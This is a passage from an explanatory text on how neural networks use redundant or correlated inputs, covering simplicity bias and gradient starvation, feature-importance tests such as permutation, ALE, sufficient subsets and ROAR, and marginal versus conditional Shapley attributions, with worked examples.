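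These results fit the theory but don't prove that missing views explain the gain. In *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) challenged a related prediction. In self-distillation, a network learns to match the outputs of an earlier network with the same architecture. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, the new network acquires the earlier one's views and adds some of its own, so Pham and colleagues reasoned that further rounds should keep adding views. In one of their settings, accuracy on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset rose from 95.57% to 95.84% after one round, then fell to 95.60% and 95.59% after the next two. In another, it rose in all three rounds, from 97.15% to 97.44%. Changes this small are hard to interpret at such high accuracy, and the objection concerns distillation more than the role of the seed.

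### When one input is simpler than the rest

When redundant inputs are similarly hard to learn, chance can affect which one a network uses, but a clear difference in difficulty can produce the same choice in every run. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets to measure this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. In one dataset, each example has 50 coordinates, and each coordinate determines the class on its own. A single threshold on the first coordinate separates the classes. Along each of the other coordinates, the classes alternate in five bands, so a classifier needs four linear pieces to separate them. A random rotation mixes the coordinates before the network receives them.

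Shah and colleagues tested which coordinates a trained network used by replacing some of them with values drawn independently of the class. They then measured how well the network's outputs ranked the two classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.5 when they randomised the simple coordinate but stayed at 1.0 when they randomised all the complex ones, even with 249 complex coordinates and one simple one. Networks trained without the simple coordinate learned the complex ones well, so the amount of data and the size of the network were sufficient for learning them.

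The same happened with images. Each image had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard architectures relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

The bias can also reduce accuracy. In another dataset, the simple coordinate predicted the class only 95% of the time, while each complex coordinate, now with seven bands, predicted it perfectly. The networks still used only the simple coordinate and had a test accuracy of about 95%. An average of several networks did not use the complex coordinates either, and neither did networks trained with weight decay or dropout in the experiments with perfectly predictive coordinates. Averaging helps when networks trained from different seeds learn different views, but here they all learned to use the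 same coordinate. The even splits from dropout in the linear model also assume that the inputs are equally easy for the model to use.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found a less extreme preference in images of coloured, textured shapes. To measure what a network encodes, they froze it and trained a linear classifier to read a property, such as colour, from a layer's activations, a method called *decoding*. When colour and shape both determined the label, colour was much easier to decode from the trained network, and when shape and texture both did, shape was easier to decode than texture. The order was the same before training, which suggests that one could predict which of several redundant properties a network will use without training it. In some layers, training made the less favoured property harder to decode.

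They also varied how well each property predicted the label. Half of 32 binary inputs carried an easy property, which a single linear layer could extract, and the other half carried a hard one, which required an exclusive-or. The hard property's agreement with the label was fixed at 90%. The network relied more on the easy property even when it agreed with the label only 80% of the time. However, these networks trained on only 256 examples, and the amount of data affects the result.

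### Gradient starvation

*Gradient starvation*, a term introduced in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), helps explain why a network stops after learning the first sufficient input. Most classifiers train on *cross-entropy*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. With two classes, the gradient from an example is proportional to the probability the network assigns to the wrong class. If the network's output favours the correct class by a margin m, that probability is 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.5 at m = 0 and 0.0067 at m = 5. Once one input has brought the margin to 5, the example changes the weights of all other inputs about 75 times less than it did at the start.

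Starvation occurs when a network learns one input faster than another and so comes to rely on it more. It does not occur between exact copies of an input in a linear model, because their weights grow together.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally defined starvation for very wide networks, whose outputs are nearly linear in their weights. They split the training data into independent directions, each with a strength s and a response z, which measures how much the trained network's output follows that direction. Direction 1 starves direction 2 if increasing s1² lowers z2 at the end of training. They proved that, with cross-entropy loss and weight decay, this happens when s1 is larger than s2 and the two directions are weakly coupled, meaning that the same examples involve both.

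In their simplest experiment, a network with 500 hidden neurons classified points in a plane. When no straight line separated the two classes, the network learned a curved boundary that depended on both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opened a narrow gap between the classes, and the network then used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and Adam did not change this.

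Pezeshki and colleagues proposed *spectral decoupling*, which penalises the network's squared outputs instead of its squared weights. The penalty keeps margins small, so examples continue to provide gradient after the network can classify them using the first input it learns. They tested it on telling low digits from high ones in coloured images. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but in only 10% of test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training, 68.4% with spectral decoupling, and 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. The penalty allowed the shape of the digit to outweigh colour when both were present, but the network still learned colour. With the digits removed, the networks trained on coloured images with and without the penalty both followed colour and scored 9.4%. They chose the strength of the penalty using data from the test condition, so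 an analyst without such data might do worse.

### Inputs that a network encodes but does not use

A network's hidden layers can represent an input that has no effect on its output. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks to classify waterbirds and landbirds in images where the background always matched the bird. On test images that included mismatched backgrounds, accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it rose to 94%, almost the level of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The network had relied heavily on the background but could still recognise the birds.

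These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and may have learned to recognise birds there. So Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the halves always matched in training, accuracy on the worst group of mismatched images was 0%. They then froze the hidden layers and trained a new last layer on a small set of images, half of them matched and half mismatched, to test whether the hidden layers contained information about the harder picture.

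If the halves were mismatched in even 1% of training images, the new last layer classified the bottom half almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. When the halves always matched, the result depended on what the bottom half showed. For 7s and 9s, the new layer reached 99%. A control network trained only on the top half reached 92% after the same procedure, so the first network had learned something from the harder digits. For cars and trucks, the control reached only 61.4% and the network trained on both halves did about as well, which gives no sign that it had learned to tell them apart.

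The control matters because decoding can succeed without relevant training, as when Hermann and Lampinen decoded colour perfectly from some layers of untrained networks. The two lines of research are therefore compatible. A network may never learn a much harder input under exact redundancy, but when the inputs occasionally disagree, it often learns the harder one and gives it too little weight in the last layer.

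Retraining the last layer can correct the weighting. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments on the standard version of the bird task, where 95% of backgrounds match, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) compared ordinary training with a method that minimises the loss of the worst group. Worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with the other method. After both networks received a new last layer, it was 91.1% and 90%, so most of the original gap came from how the last layer weighted what the hidden layers encoded.

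Retraining the last layer has limits. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied it to medical data and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst-performing group, but the networks remained susceptible to spurious correlations. In the theory of *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training is sure to learn a good enough encoding of the input that determines the label only if that input is less noisy than the misleading one. According to *Complexity Matters* (2024), a misleading input that is easier to learn also slows the learning of the intended one, and the network still encodes the misleading input after learning the intended one well.

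How strongly a network encodes a property is also a poor guide to how much it uses that property. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report two unrelated properties through separate outputs. The easy property was the value of a single binary input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks reported both with perfect accuracy on new examples, yet the easy property accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. This was partly because the networks learned it first, and training also tends to spread simple properties over more neurons. An analyst who looked only at the main directions of variation would see two clusters corresponding to the easy property and might miss the hard one.

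### How more data changes the choice

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) explains the effect of dataset size by treating learning as compression. In this framing, a sender transmits the labels of N examples to a receiver who already has the inputs, using a message that describes a prediction rule and then corrects the rule's mistakes. The message's length is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, plus N times the average number of bits needed to encode a label with the rule's help. The theory predicts that a network will learn the rule that gives the shortest total message.

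A complicated rule gives a shorter total description than a simple one once N exceeds the extra bits needed to describe the rule divided by the bits it saves per example. Suppose that a rule based on a digit's shape takes 900 more bits to describe than one based on its colour, and that shape determines the label exactly. If colour is right 75% of the time, each label still takes 0.81 bits to encode under the colour rule, so the shape rule gives the shorter total after about 1,100 examples. If colour is right 95% of the time, each label takes only 0.29 bits, and the shape rule needs about 3,100 examples. If colour is always right, the shape rule saves no bits per example, so the colour rule gives the shorter total however much data there is. This agrees with the difference between 99% and 100% redundancy in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments.

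The same arithmetic helps explain Hermann and Lampinen's result. A property that is right 90% of the time saves 0.25 bits per example over one that is right 80% of the time, or 65 bits over 256 examples. If the exclusive-or rule takes over 65 more bits to describe than the easier property, the easier property was the better choice for a dataset of that size.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training small networks to tell digits below 5 from the rest. In one setting, colour predicted the label correctly 75% of the time and shape always did. As the dataset grew, the networks switched from colour to shape. In another setting, shape was correct only 85% of the time, and a strip of pixels at the edge of the image held one of 100 random patterns that showed how to read the label from the colour. Networks with a moderate amount of data relied on shape, but with more data they memorised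 the patterns and relied less on shape. So more data can also lead a network to use a cue that fails outside the dataset. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

The theory does not yet predict the switching point from the data alone. Marty and colleagues estimated the complexity of each rule from how quickly the same kind of network learned it on its own, so each prediction required many training runs. They also considered only rules that use separate cues, so every switch they predicted was abrupt. The networks changed gradually and relied on both cues at once near the switching point.

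## How to test which inputs a trained network relies on

An analyst can test how much a network relies on an input by changing or removing that input and measuring the effect on the output or the error. When inputs are redundant, different versions of this test can give very different numbers for the same network. Some versions break up combinations of values that always occur together in the data, some preserve them, and some train a new network.

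### Five tests on one model

If x1 and x2 are exact copies with mean zero and variance one, and the label equals their shared value, the model 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 has zero squared error. Any error after a change therefore comes from that change.

*Permuting one input* means shuffling its values among the rows and giving the shuffled data to the unchanged network. Leo Breiman introduced this test for random forests in 2001. Replacing x1 with x1′ changes the output by 0.5·(x1′ − x1). The old and new values are independent, so their difference has variance 2, and the mean squared error rises by 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Permuting x2 gives the same result. The test measures how much the network relies on one input while the others keep their true values.

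*Permuting a group together* applies the same shuffle to both columns, so each row gets a matching pair from another row. The output changes by x1′ − x1 and the error rises by 2. This is four times the increase from shuffling one input, because the two changes add up before they are squared. The test measures how much the network relies on the information in the pair, whichever input supplies it.

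*Conditional resampling* replaces x1 with a value drawn from its distribution given the other inputs. Because x1 always equals x2, the new value is the same as the old one, and the error does not change. This test measures how much the network's accuracy depends on the part of x1 that the other inputs do not determine.

To *drop an input and retrain*, the analyst deletes the x1 column, trains a new model on x2 alone and compares the errors. The new model gives x2 a weight of 1, so the error again does not rise. This shows what the training method can achieve without x1, but not how the original network works.

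A *cue-conflict test* gives the network examples in which redundant inputs disagree, to see which one the output follows. When x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, the model outputs 0, halfway between the two inputs.

All these results are correct. The model responds to x1 when x2 stays fixed, it has no source of information besides the pair, and x2 could fully replace x1. The table adds two other models that fit the same data perfectly:

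| Test | Weights (0.5, 0.5) | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (3, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permute x1: rise in error | 0.5 | 2 | 18 |
| Permute x2: rise in error | 0.5 | 0 | 8 |
| Permute both together: rise in error | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Resample x1 given x2: rise in error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop x1 and retrain: rise in error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cue conflict: output at x1 = 1, x2 = −1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Only permuting one input and the cue conflict distinguish the three models, because only these tests use off-data inputs, where the models differ.

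### When inputs only partly overlap

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) derives how much each of these tests raises the mean squared error of a linear model fitted by least squares. Permuting an input raises the error by twice the input's squared weight times its variance. The formula for conditional resampling is the same, except that it uses only the part of the variance that the other inputs don't explain. Dropping the input and retraining raises the error about half as much as conditional resampling does.

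Suppose x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9 instead of being exact copies, and the label is still 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2. Each input then leaves 19% of the other's variance unexplained. Permuting x1 still raises the error by 0.5, but resampling x1 given x2 raises it by only 0.095, and dropping x1 and retraining raises it by 0.048. Permuting both inputs together raises the error by 1.9.

The low scores can mislead someone who wants to know which inputs the network uses. Suppose a model gives weights of 1 to two inputs correlated at 0.99 and a weight of 0.2 to an unrelated third input, all with variance one. Conditional resampling scores the first two at 0.04 each and the third at 0.08, so the input with a fifth of the weight ranks first. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider this as serious a fault as the problems with ordinary permutation.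 It is a fault only if the score is meant to describe reliance. The ranking is correct as a measure of what the model would lose without each input's own contribution. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, also warn that switching from unconditional to conditional permutation changes what the result means.

Permuting inputs as a group avoids this problem. In the same example, permuting the first two inputs together raises the error by almost 8, a hundred times the third input's score. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or permuting pairs of inputs together and then retraining, as the most reliable check they know. They note that the joint result cannot be inferred from scores for single inputs. The analyst has to choose the groups first, for instance with the clustering methods described earlier. Permuting a group can still create off-data inputs if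 the group is correlated with inputs outside it.

Conditional resampling is also difficult in practice, because the analyst must estimate how each input depends on the others. One method sorts rows into bins with similar values of the other inputs and shuffles x1 only within each bin, but with many inputs the bins have to be wide to contain enough rows. Another method predicts x1 from the other inputs, shuffles the prediction errors between rows and adds them back to the predictions. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, applied this second method to two inputs that were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and had a correlation of 0.95, and some of the new points fell outside that range.

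Their remedy is to convert each input's values to the matching quantiles of a normal distribution, shuffle the prediction errors on that scale and convert back. They proved that the new rows follow the original distribution if the converted inputs are jointly normal, but real data may not meet this condition. For example, if x1 varies widely when x2 is high and hardly at all when x2 is low, a large error shuffled into a row with low x2 can still produce an input unlike the original data.

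Retraining requires no model of the inputs, but it takes at least one training run per input. A variant shuffles the input instead of deleting it before retraining, which keeps the number of inputs the same. Hooker and Mentch compared this variant with ordinary permutation on hourly bicycle rentals, using a random forest with 14 inputs. Temperature ranked as important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant after retraining. One would expect this pattern if the forest uses temperature but other inputs, such as the month, can largely replace it.

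### Why permutation can mislead

In a linear model, permutation importance depends on the weights, however correlated the inputs are. In more flexible models, it also depends on how the model behaves far from its training data. For instance, if a hospital's model uses sex and pregnancy status, permuting pregnancy status creates records of pregnant men. The training data has no such records, so the model's predictions for them are extrapolations.

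Hooker and Mentch measured the effect in a simulation with ten inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The label was a weighted sum of the inputs plus a little noise, with weights of 1 for x1 to x5, 0 for x6, and 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5 for x7 to x10. All inputs were independent except x1 and x2, whose correlation was either 0 or 0.9. They trained random forests, neural networks with one hidden layer of 20 neurons, and linear models on 2,000 rows, then ranked the inputs by permutation importance.

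With no correlation, all three kinds of model ranked the inputs in the order of their coefficients. With a correlation of 0.9, the linear models kept this order, but the forests and the neural networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, although all five have the same coefficient. They often ranked x1 and x2 above x9 too, although x9's larger coefficient should make it 44% more important. In a variant where x1 and x2 had coefficients of only 0.8, more data removed the error when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong, the two inputs still ranked too high with 5,000 rows.

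To find the cause, the researchers used a simpler problem in which the label depended only on x1, and x2 was an irrelevant input whose correlation with x1 was 0.9. The training points lay along the diagonal of a square, while the permuted points filled the whole square. The random forest correctly responded to x1 alone near the diagonal, but it also responded to x2 in the empty corners.

A decision tree predicts the average label of the training rows that fall into the same box as the new point. Almost no rows have high x1 and low x2, so the box for such a point may extend to rows where both inputs are high or to rows where both are low, depending on the tree's splits. If it extends to rows where both are low, the tree predicts a low label even though x1 is high. Permuting x2 therefore changes the forest's predictions and gives x2 importance even though it has no effect on the label.

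Across 100 neural networks trained on data of this kind, predictions agreed near the diagonal and varied much more away from it. Because the loss squares each error, these variations cannot cancel out between rows, so they increase the measured importance of whichever input was permuted.

The size of the distortion depends on the model and the data. In another simulation, Zhu and Apley trained a neural network, a boosted-tree model and a random forest on 10,000 rows with four inputs, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. Each model explained about 97% of the variance. Permutation importance ranked the inputs correctly for the neural network but put two of them in the wrong order for the random forest. Good accuracy on held-out rows therefore does not guarantee that permutation importance is reliable, because those rows do not test the model away from the data.

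### Whether off-data behaviour should count

The usual reply to this criticism is that a network's behaviour includes its outputs for inputs unlike the data, so its response at x1 = 1, x2 = 0 is as much a part of that behaviour as its response at x1 = 1, x2 = 1. On this view, permutation correctly measures the forest's response to x2 in the empty corners, and the forest has learned something wrong.

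*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) argues that most explanations should describe a model where it is qualified to make predictions. Models that fit the same data equally well disagree where they extrapolate, so an explanation based on those regions is hard to interpret. The paper accepts that probing a model in those regions still gives further insight into it and can help with debugging and robustness checks.

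Which side is right depends on whether the inputs could stop being correlated when the network is in use. If x1 and x2 are readings from two sensors, one sensor may fail, so permuting one input gives a useful warning. After such a failure, a model with weights (3, −2) would make much larger errors than one with weights (0.5, 0.5). Zhu and Apley make a similar point about correlated inputs that someone may later control independently. But shuffling hospital data can also create records of pregnant men, which the model won't encounter in use, so its output for those records is a poor reason to call an input important.

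### Accumulated local effects

Zhu and Apley propose a measure that changes one input at a time, as permutation does, but only by small amounts. It builds on *accumulated local effects*, a method for plotting how a model's output depends on an input. For an input x1, the analyst divides its range into intervals that contain equal numbers of rows. For each row, the analyst sets x1 to the upper and then the lower end of its interval, keeping the other inputs fixed, and records the difference in output. The analyst then averages the differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right to get a curve. The importance of x1 is the variance of this curve over the data.

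Averaging can hide an interaction, such as when x1 raises the output in half the rows and lowers it in the other half. Zhu and Apley therefore also define a total importance, which links individual differences from neighbouring intervals into many curves and takes the variance across all of them. Both versions need only two model evaluations per row for each input, without retraining or a model of the inputs.

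In the model 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2, each curve is a straight line with a slope of 0.5, so both inputs have an importance of 0.25. For any linear model, this importance is half of what permutation gives, so both methods rank the inputs the same way. The two methods can differ when a model is nonlinear. Zhu and Apley tested this with two nearly identical inputs, scattered around a diagonal, and a label equal to x1 + x2² plus noise. Both inputs are about equally important to this label. They trained 100 neural networks, each on a new sample of 200 rows.

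Both measures were about right on average, but permutation importance varied much more across networks. Zhu and Apley took the square root of each importance to express it in the units of the output. With permutation, the standard deviation across networks was 27% of the mean for x1 and 36% for x2. With accumulated local effects, it was 13% and 10%. The most lopsided pair of scores for the two inputs was 0.20 and 0.93 with permutation, and 0.20 and 0.38 with accumulated local effects.

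Small steps reduce extrapolation but cannot remove it when inputs are very similar. If x1 and x2 are exact copies, changing x1 alone always produces a combination that never occurs in the data. The weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) on the two inputs then give x1 importances of 1, 0.25 and 9, even though all three pairs make the same predictions on the data. With near copies, the steps stay within the data only if the intervals are narrower than the usual gap between the two inputs.

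### Making redundant cues disagree

Cue-conflict tests are most common for images and text, where shuffling a single pixel or word position has little meaning. The experimenter builds examples in which two cues indicate different classes, such as a waterbird on a land background, and counts how often the network's prediction matches each cue.

Counting which cue a network follows when two cues conflict can exaggerate a small difference in reliance. Suppose a classifier chooses the positive class whenever 0.6·x1 + 0.4·x2 is above zero. If x1 and x2 are always 1 or −1, the classifier follows x1 in every conflict, so the count is 100% to 0%, even though x2 has two thirds of the weight of x1. Varying the strength of one cue is more informative. In this example, the classifier follows x2 once its magnitude is more than 1.5 times that of x1, and 1.5 is the ratio of x1's weight to x2's.

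A wrong answer on a conflicting example may also mean either that the network can't detect the intended cue or that it detects it but gives more weight to the other. Testing with the second cue made neutral distinguishes these explanations, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with plain grey backgrounds in their bird experiments. If the cues always agree in training, conflicting examples fall outside the training data, as permuted rows do, so the result describes how the network handles conflicts that were absent from training.

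### Sufficient input subsets

The tests so far measure what happens when information is lost or contradicted. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, instead looked for small sets of inputs that are enough to produce a decision on their own. A *sufficient input subset* is a minimal set of inputs in one example that keeps the network's output at or above a chosen threshold when all other inputs are masked, usually by replacing each one with its average over the data.

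Their search, called backward selection, has four steps:

1. Start with every input visible. Mask each one in turn, see which masking leaves the output highest, and mask that input for good.
2. Repeat until every input is masked, and record the order. The inputs that mattered most for the output tend to be masked last.
3. Starting from a fully masked example, restore inputs in reverse order until the output reaches the threshold. The restored inputs are the first sufficient subset.
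4. Mask that subset permanently and run the search again on the remaining inputs. Stop when those inputs together no longer reach the threshold.

The search in step 2 continues to the end, even after the output falls below the threshold, because the output can recover as more inputs are masked. Each subset is enough by itself to reach the threshold, and the subsets never overlap because each run excludes the inputs found in earlier runs.

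*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule-based model that can serve as an example. It scores a film review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" gets 0.7. With a threshold of 0.6, backward selection can mask every word except "nice" without changing the score, so "nice" is the first subset. With "nice" masked, the review still scores 0.6 because it contains "good", so "good" is the second subset. The remaining words score 0, which is below the threshold, so the search stops. With a threshold of 0.7, "nice" would be the only subset.

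Sufficient subsets can reveal a difference that permutation misses. If x1 and x2 are exact copies and their average fits the label perfectly, so do their maximum and their minimum. Permuting either input raises the squared error by 1 for both the maximum and the minimum. Suppose the shared value is 2, the mask is 0 and the threshold is 1.5. The maximum has two sufficient subsets, x1 alone and x2 alone, because either copy can produce the output. The minimum has one, containing both inputs, because masking either copy lowers the output to 0.

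Carter and colleagues applied the method to a network that rated beers from written reviews. In one review with a positive rating for aroma, they found three separate groups of words, each sufficient on its own for that rating. Deleting any one group would have left the decision unchanged, so someone who tested the network by removing only that group could have wrongly concluded that the network did not use it.

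The search does not find every sufficient subset. Camburu and colleagues describe a model that rates a beer's taste from the review "Tastes good, refreshing". The word "Tastes" with either adjective is enough for the same score, but the search cannot find the second subset once the first has used "Tastes". Masking can also create a false subset. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", their model connects each "amazing" with the nearest aspect of the beer. Masking everything except "Tastes" and the second "amazing" leaves taste as the only aspect, so the model connects that "amazing" with taste. These two words form a sufficient subset, although the second "amazing" did not affect the taste rating in the full review.

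### Small pixel subsets in image classifiers

A follow-up, *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020), used backward selection to keep only 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 image, about 50 out of 1,024. One of the networks, ResNet18, classified 95.2% of full images correctly and 94.8% of these subsets. On random subsets of the same size, its accuracy fell to 10.1%, about the level of guessing. Four people who tried to classify the selected subsets averaged 19.2%.

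New networks trained only on the selected pixels reached 95.0% accuracy, compared with 51.3% for networks trained on random ones. Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels contain statistical patterns that generalise to new images. The positions of the pixels may also have helped. They were selected to support a network's prediction from the whole image, so the pattern of visible and masked pixels could itself reveal the class.

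The subsets did not transfer well between trained networks. A second ResNet18, trained from different starting weights, had an accuracy of 25.8% when it classified the pixels chosen for the first. The two networks evidently responded to different pixels, although both were accurate on full images. Averaging several networks produced larger sufficient subsets, as expected if the members rely on different parts of the image.

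A single network can have several subsets of pixels that are each sufficient for its decision. For one architecture, the selected pixels clustered along the bottom edge of the image, which the researchers traced to how their search broke ties. A second search method found different subsets that were also sufficient. Finding a subset therefore proves that those pixels are enough for the decision under the chosen mask, but not that the network needs them or ignores the rest.

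### Benchmarks that remove inputs and retrain

Researchers also use removal to compare attribution methods. If an attribution correctly identifies the important pixels, removing those pixels should reduce accuracy more than removing others. But accuracy may fall just because the network has never seen images with missing pixels.

Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tried to solve this with RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. (Mentch's co-author is Giles Hooker.) ROAR ranks the pixels of every training and test image by their attributions, replaces a chosen percentage of the top-ranked ones with the average colour, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. A larger fall in accuracy gives the attribution method a better score.

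The benchmark's control experiment shows how much retraining matters. A network trained on ImageNet classified 76.7% of intact images correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the altered images were unlike those the network was trained on, and a random tenth of the pixels still held much of the information about the class. Several common attribution methods did no better than a random ranking of pixels in this benchmark.

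Retraining also changes what the benchmark measures. Suppose that x1 and x2 are exact copies, x3 is an independent input, all three have variance one, and the label is x1 + 0.1·x3. The network under study has weights of 1, 0 and 0.1, so the correct ranking of its reliance is x1, x3, x2. The table shows the squared error of a linear model retrained after each removal, where a higher error means a better ROAR score:

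| Ranking | Error after removing one input | Error after removing two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x3, x2 (correct) | 0 | 0.01 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 0 | 1 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The correct ranking never scores better than either wrong one. Removing x1 has no effect because the new model learns to use x2, which the original network ignored. The second ranking scores best because following it removes both copies, even though it puts an unused input above one that the network uses. ROAR gives higher scores to attributions that find all the information in the data about the label, but the original network may use only part of that information.

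Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy might not fall until every member of a redundant set has been removed. They suggest measuring accuracy at many levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop. This helps when an attribution ranks the whole set near the top, but not when the network relies on one member and a correct attribution ranks the others at the bottom.

Redundancy between neighbouring pixels creates a related bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of randomly removing half of each image in a dataset of bird photographs. Neither used any information about a network. After retraining, accuracy was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a single rectangle. Scattered removal leaves neighbours that carry much the same information, while a rectangle removes them too.

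An attribution method can therefore improve its ROAR score by producing smoother maps. Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps without using the images or the network, so the blurring could not add information about either. It still lowered accuracy after retraining, and so improved the score, in 76 of 81 comparisons.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can also use the positions of the removed pixels as a clue. If an attribution method correctly marks every pixel of a bird, replacing them with a uniform colour leaves a bird-shaped silhouette. The retrained network may recognise the silhouette, so its accuracy stays high and the attribution method scores poorly even though it marked the right pixels.

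## How to divide credit for a prediction among correlated inputs

The tests so far score an input over a whole dataset, but people often need an explanation of a single prediction, such as the score that led a bank to refuse a particular loan. The usual explanation gives each input an amount of credit, called an attribution, and the attributions add up to the prediction. When inputs are correlated, the analyst has to decide whether to credit an input that the model never uses but that helps to predict the inputs it does use.

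### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. When the rule is used to explain a model's prediction, the inputs are the participants, and the amount to divide is the output for that example minus the average output.

The rule needs a *value function*, v(S), which gives the expected output when only the inputs in the set S are available. With no inputs available, v is the average output, and with all of them it is the prediction. Now suppose that someone reveals the inputs one at a time in a random order. Each input gets the change in v at the moment of its arrival, averaged over all possible orders. For n inputs, the formula for the *Shapley value* of input i is

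φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs there are two orders, so the formula for input 1 is φ₁ = ½·[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½·[v({1, 2}) − v({2})], where ∅ is the empty set.

Shapley proved that no other rule has all four of these properties. The credits add up to the total. Two inputs that always change v by the same amount get equal credit. An input that never changes v gets none. If two value functions are added, each input's credits add up too.

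These properties concern v but don't specify how to calculate it. A network with 20 inputs can't run on only 12 of them, so the other eight need values. As before, the marginal version fills them in without regard to the available inputs, while the conditional version uses their distribution given the available inputs. The two versions agree when the inputs are independent.

### One prediction, two answers

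Suppose a model computes f = x1 and ignores its second input, x2. Both inputs are normally distributed with mean zero and variance one, their correlation is 0.9, and both equal 1 in the example to explain. The prediction is 1 and the average output is 0, so there is one unit of credit to divide.

| Inputs available | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.9 |
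| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the third row. The marginal version draws x1 from all its values, which average 0. The conditional version draws x1 from the values that occur when x2 = 1, which average 0.9.

Under the marginal version, x1 gets ½·(1 − 0) + ½·(1 − 0) = 1 and x2 gets ½·(0 − 0) + ½·(1 − 1) = 0. Under the conditional version, x1 gets ½·(1 − 0) + ½·(1 − 0.9) = 0.55 and x2 gets ½·(0.9 − 0) + ½·(1 − 1) = 0.45. So x2 gets almost half the credit even though the model doesn't use it. This is consistent with Shapley's third property, because revealing x2 first changes the conditional v.

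The conditional credits can look odd even when the prediction is average. If x1 = 0 and x2 = 0.5, the model outputs its average, 0, and the marginal version gives both inputs a credit of 0. The conditional version gives x2 a credit of 0.225 and x1 a credit of −0.225, because learning x2 raises the expected output and then learning x1 brings it back to 0.

The choice of version also determines whether an attribution can tell apart two models that fit the data equally well. The table shows exact copies, both equal to 1, under three pairs of weights that give the same predictions on every row of data:

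| Weights on x1 and x2 | Marginal credit | Conditional credit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (3, −2) | 3 and −2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The conditional version evaluates a model only on combinations of values that occur in the data. These three models agree on those combinations, so it divides credit the same way for all three and can't show which copy a network uses. The marginal version can, because it also evaluates the model on combinations that don't occur in the data, but its results depend on behaviour that the data did not determine.

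### The causal argument for the marginal version

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal version by treating the model's inputs as causes of its output. They distinguish a person's real properties, such as income and debt, from the numbers entered into the model. A person's income may affect their debt, but entering a different income doesn't change the debt field. Setting some fields by hand and letting the rest vary as usual gives exactly the marginal v(S). Because the entered numbers determine the output, the calculation doesn't require knowing how income and debt affect each other.

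On this view, giving credit to an input that the model ignores is a mistake. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the model is again f = x1, and x2 is an exact copy of x1 that takes the values 0 and 1 equally often. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. The conditional version gives each input 0.25, and the marginal version gives all 0.5 to x1.

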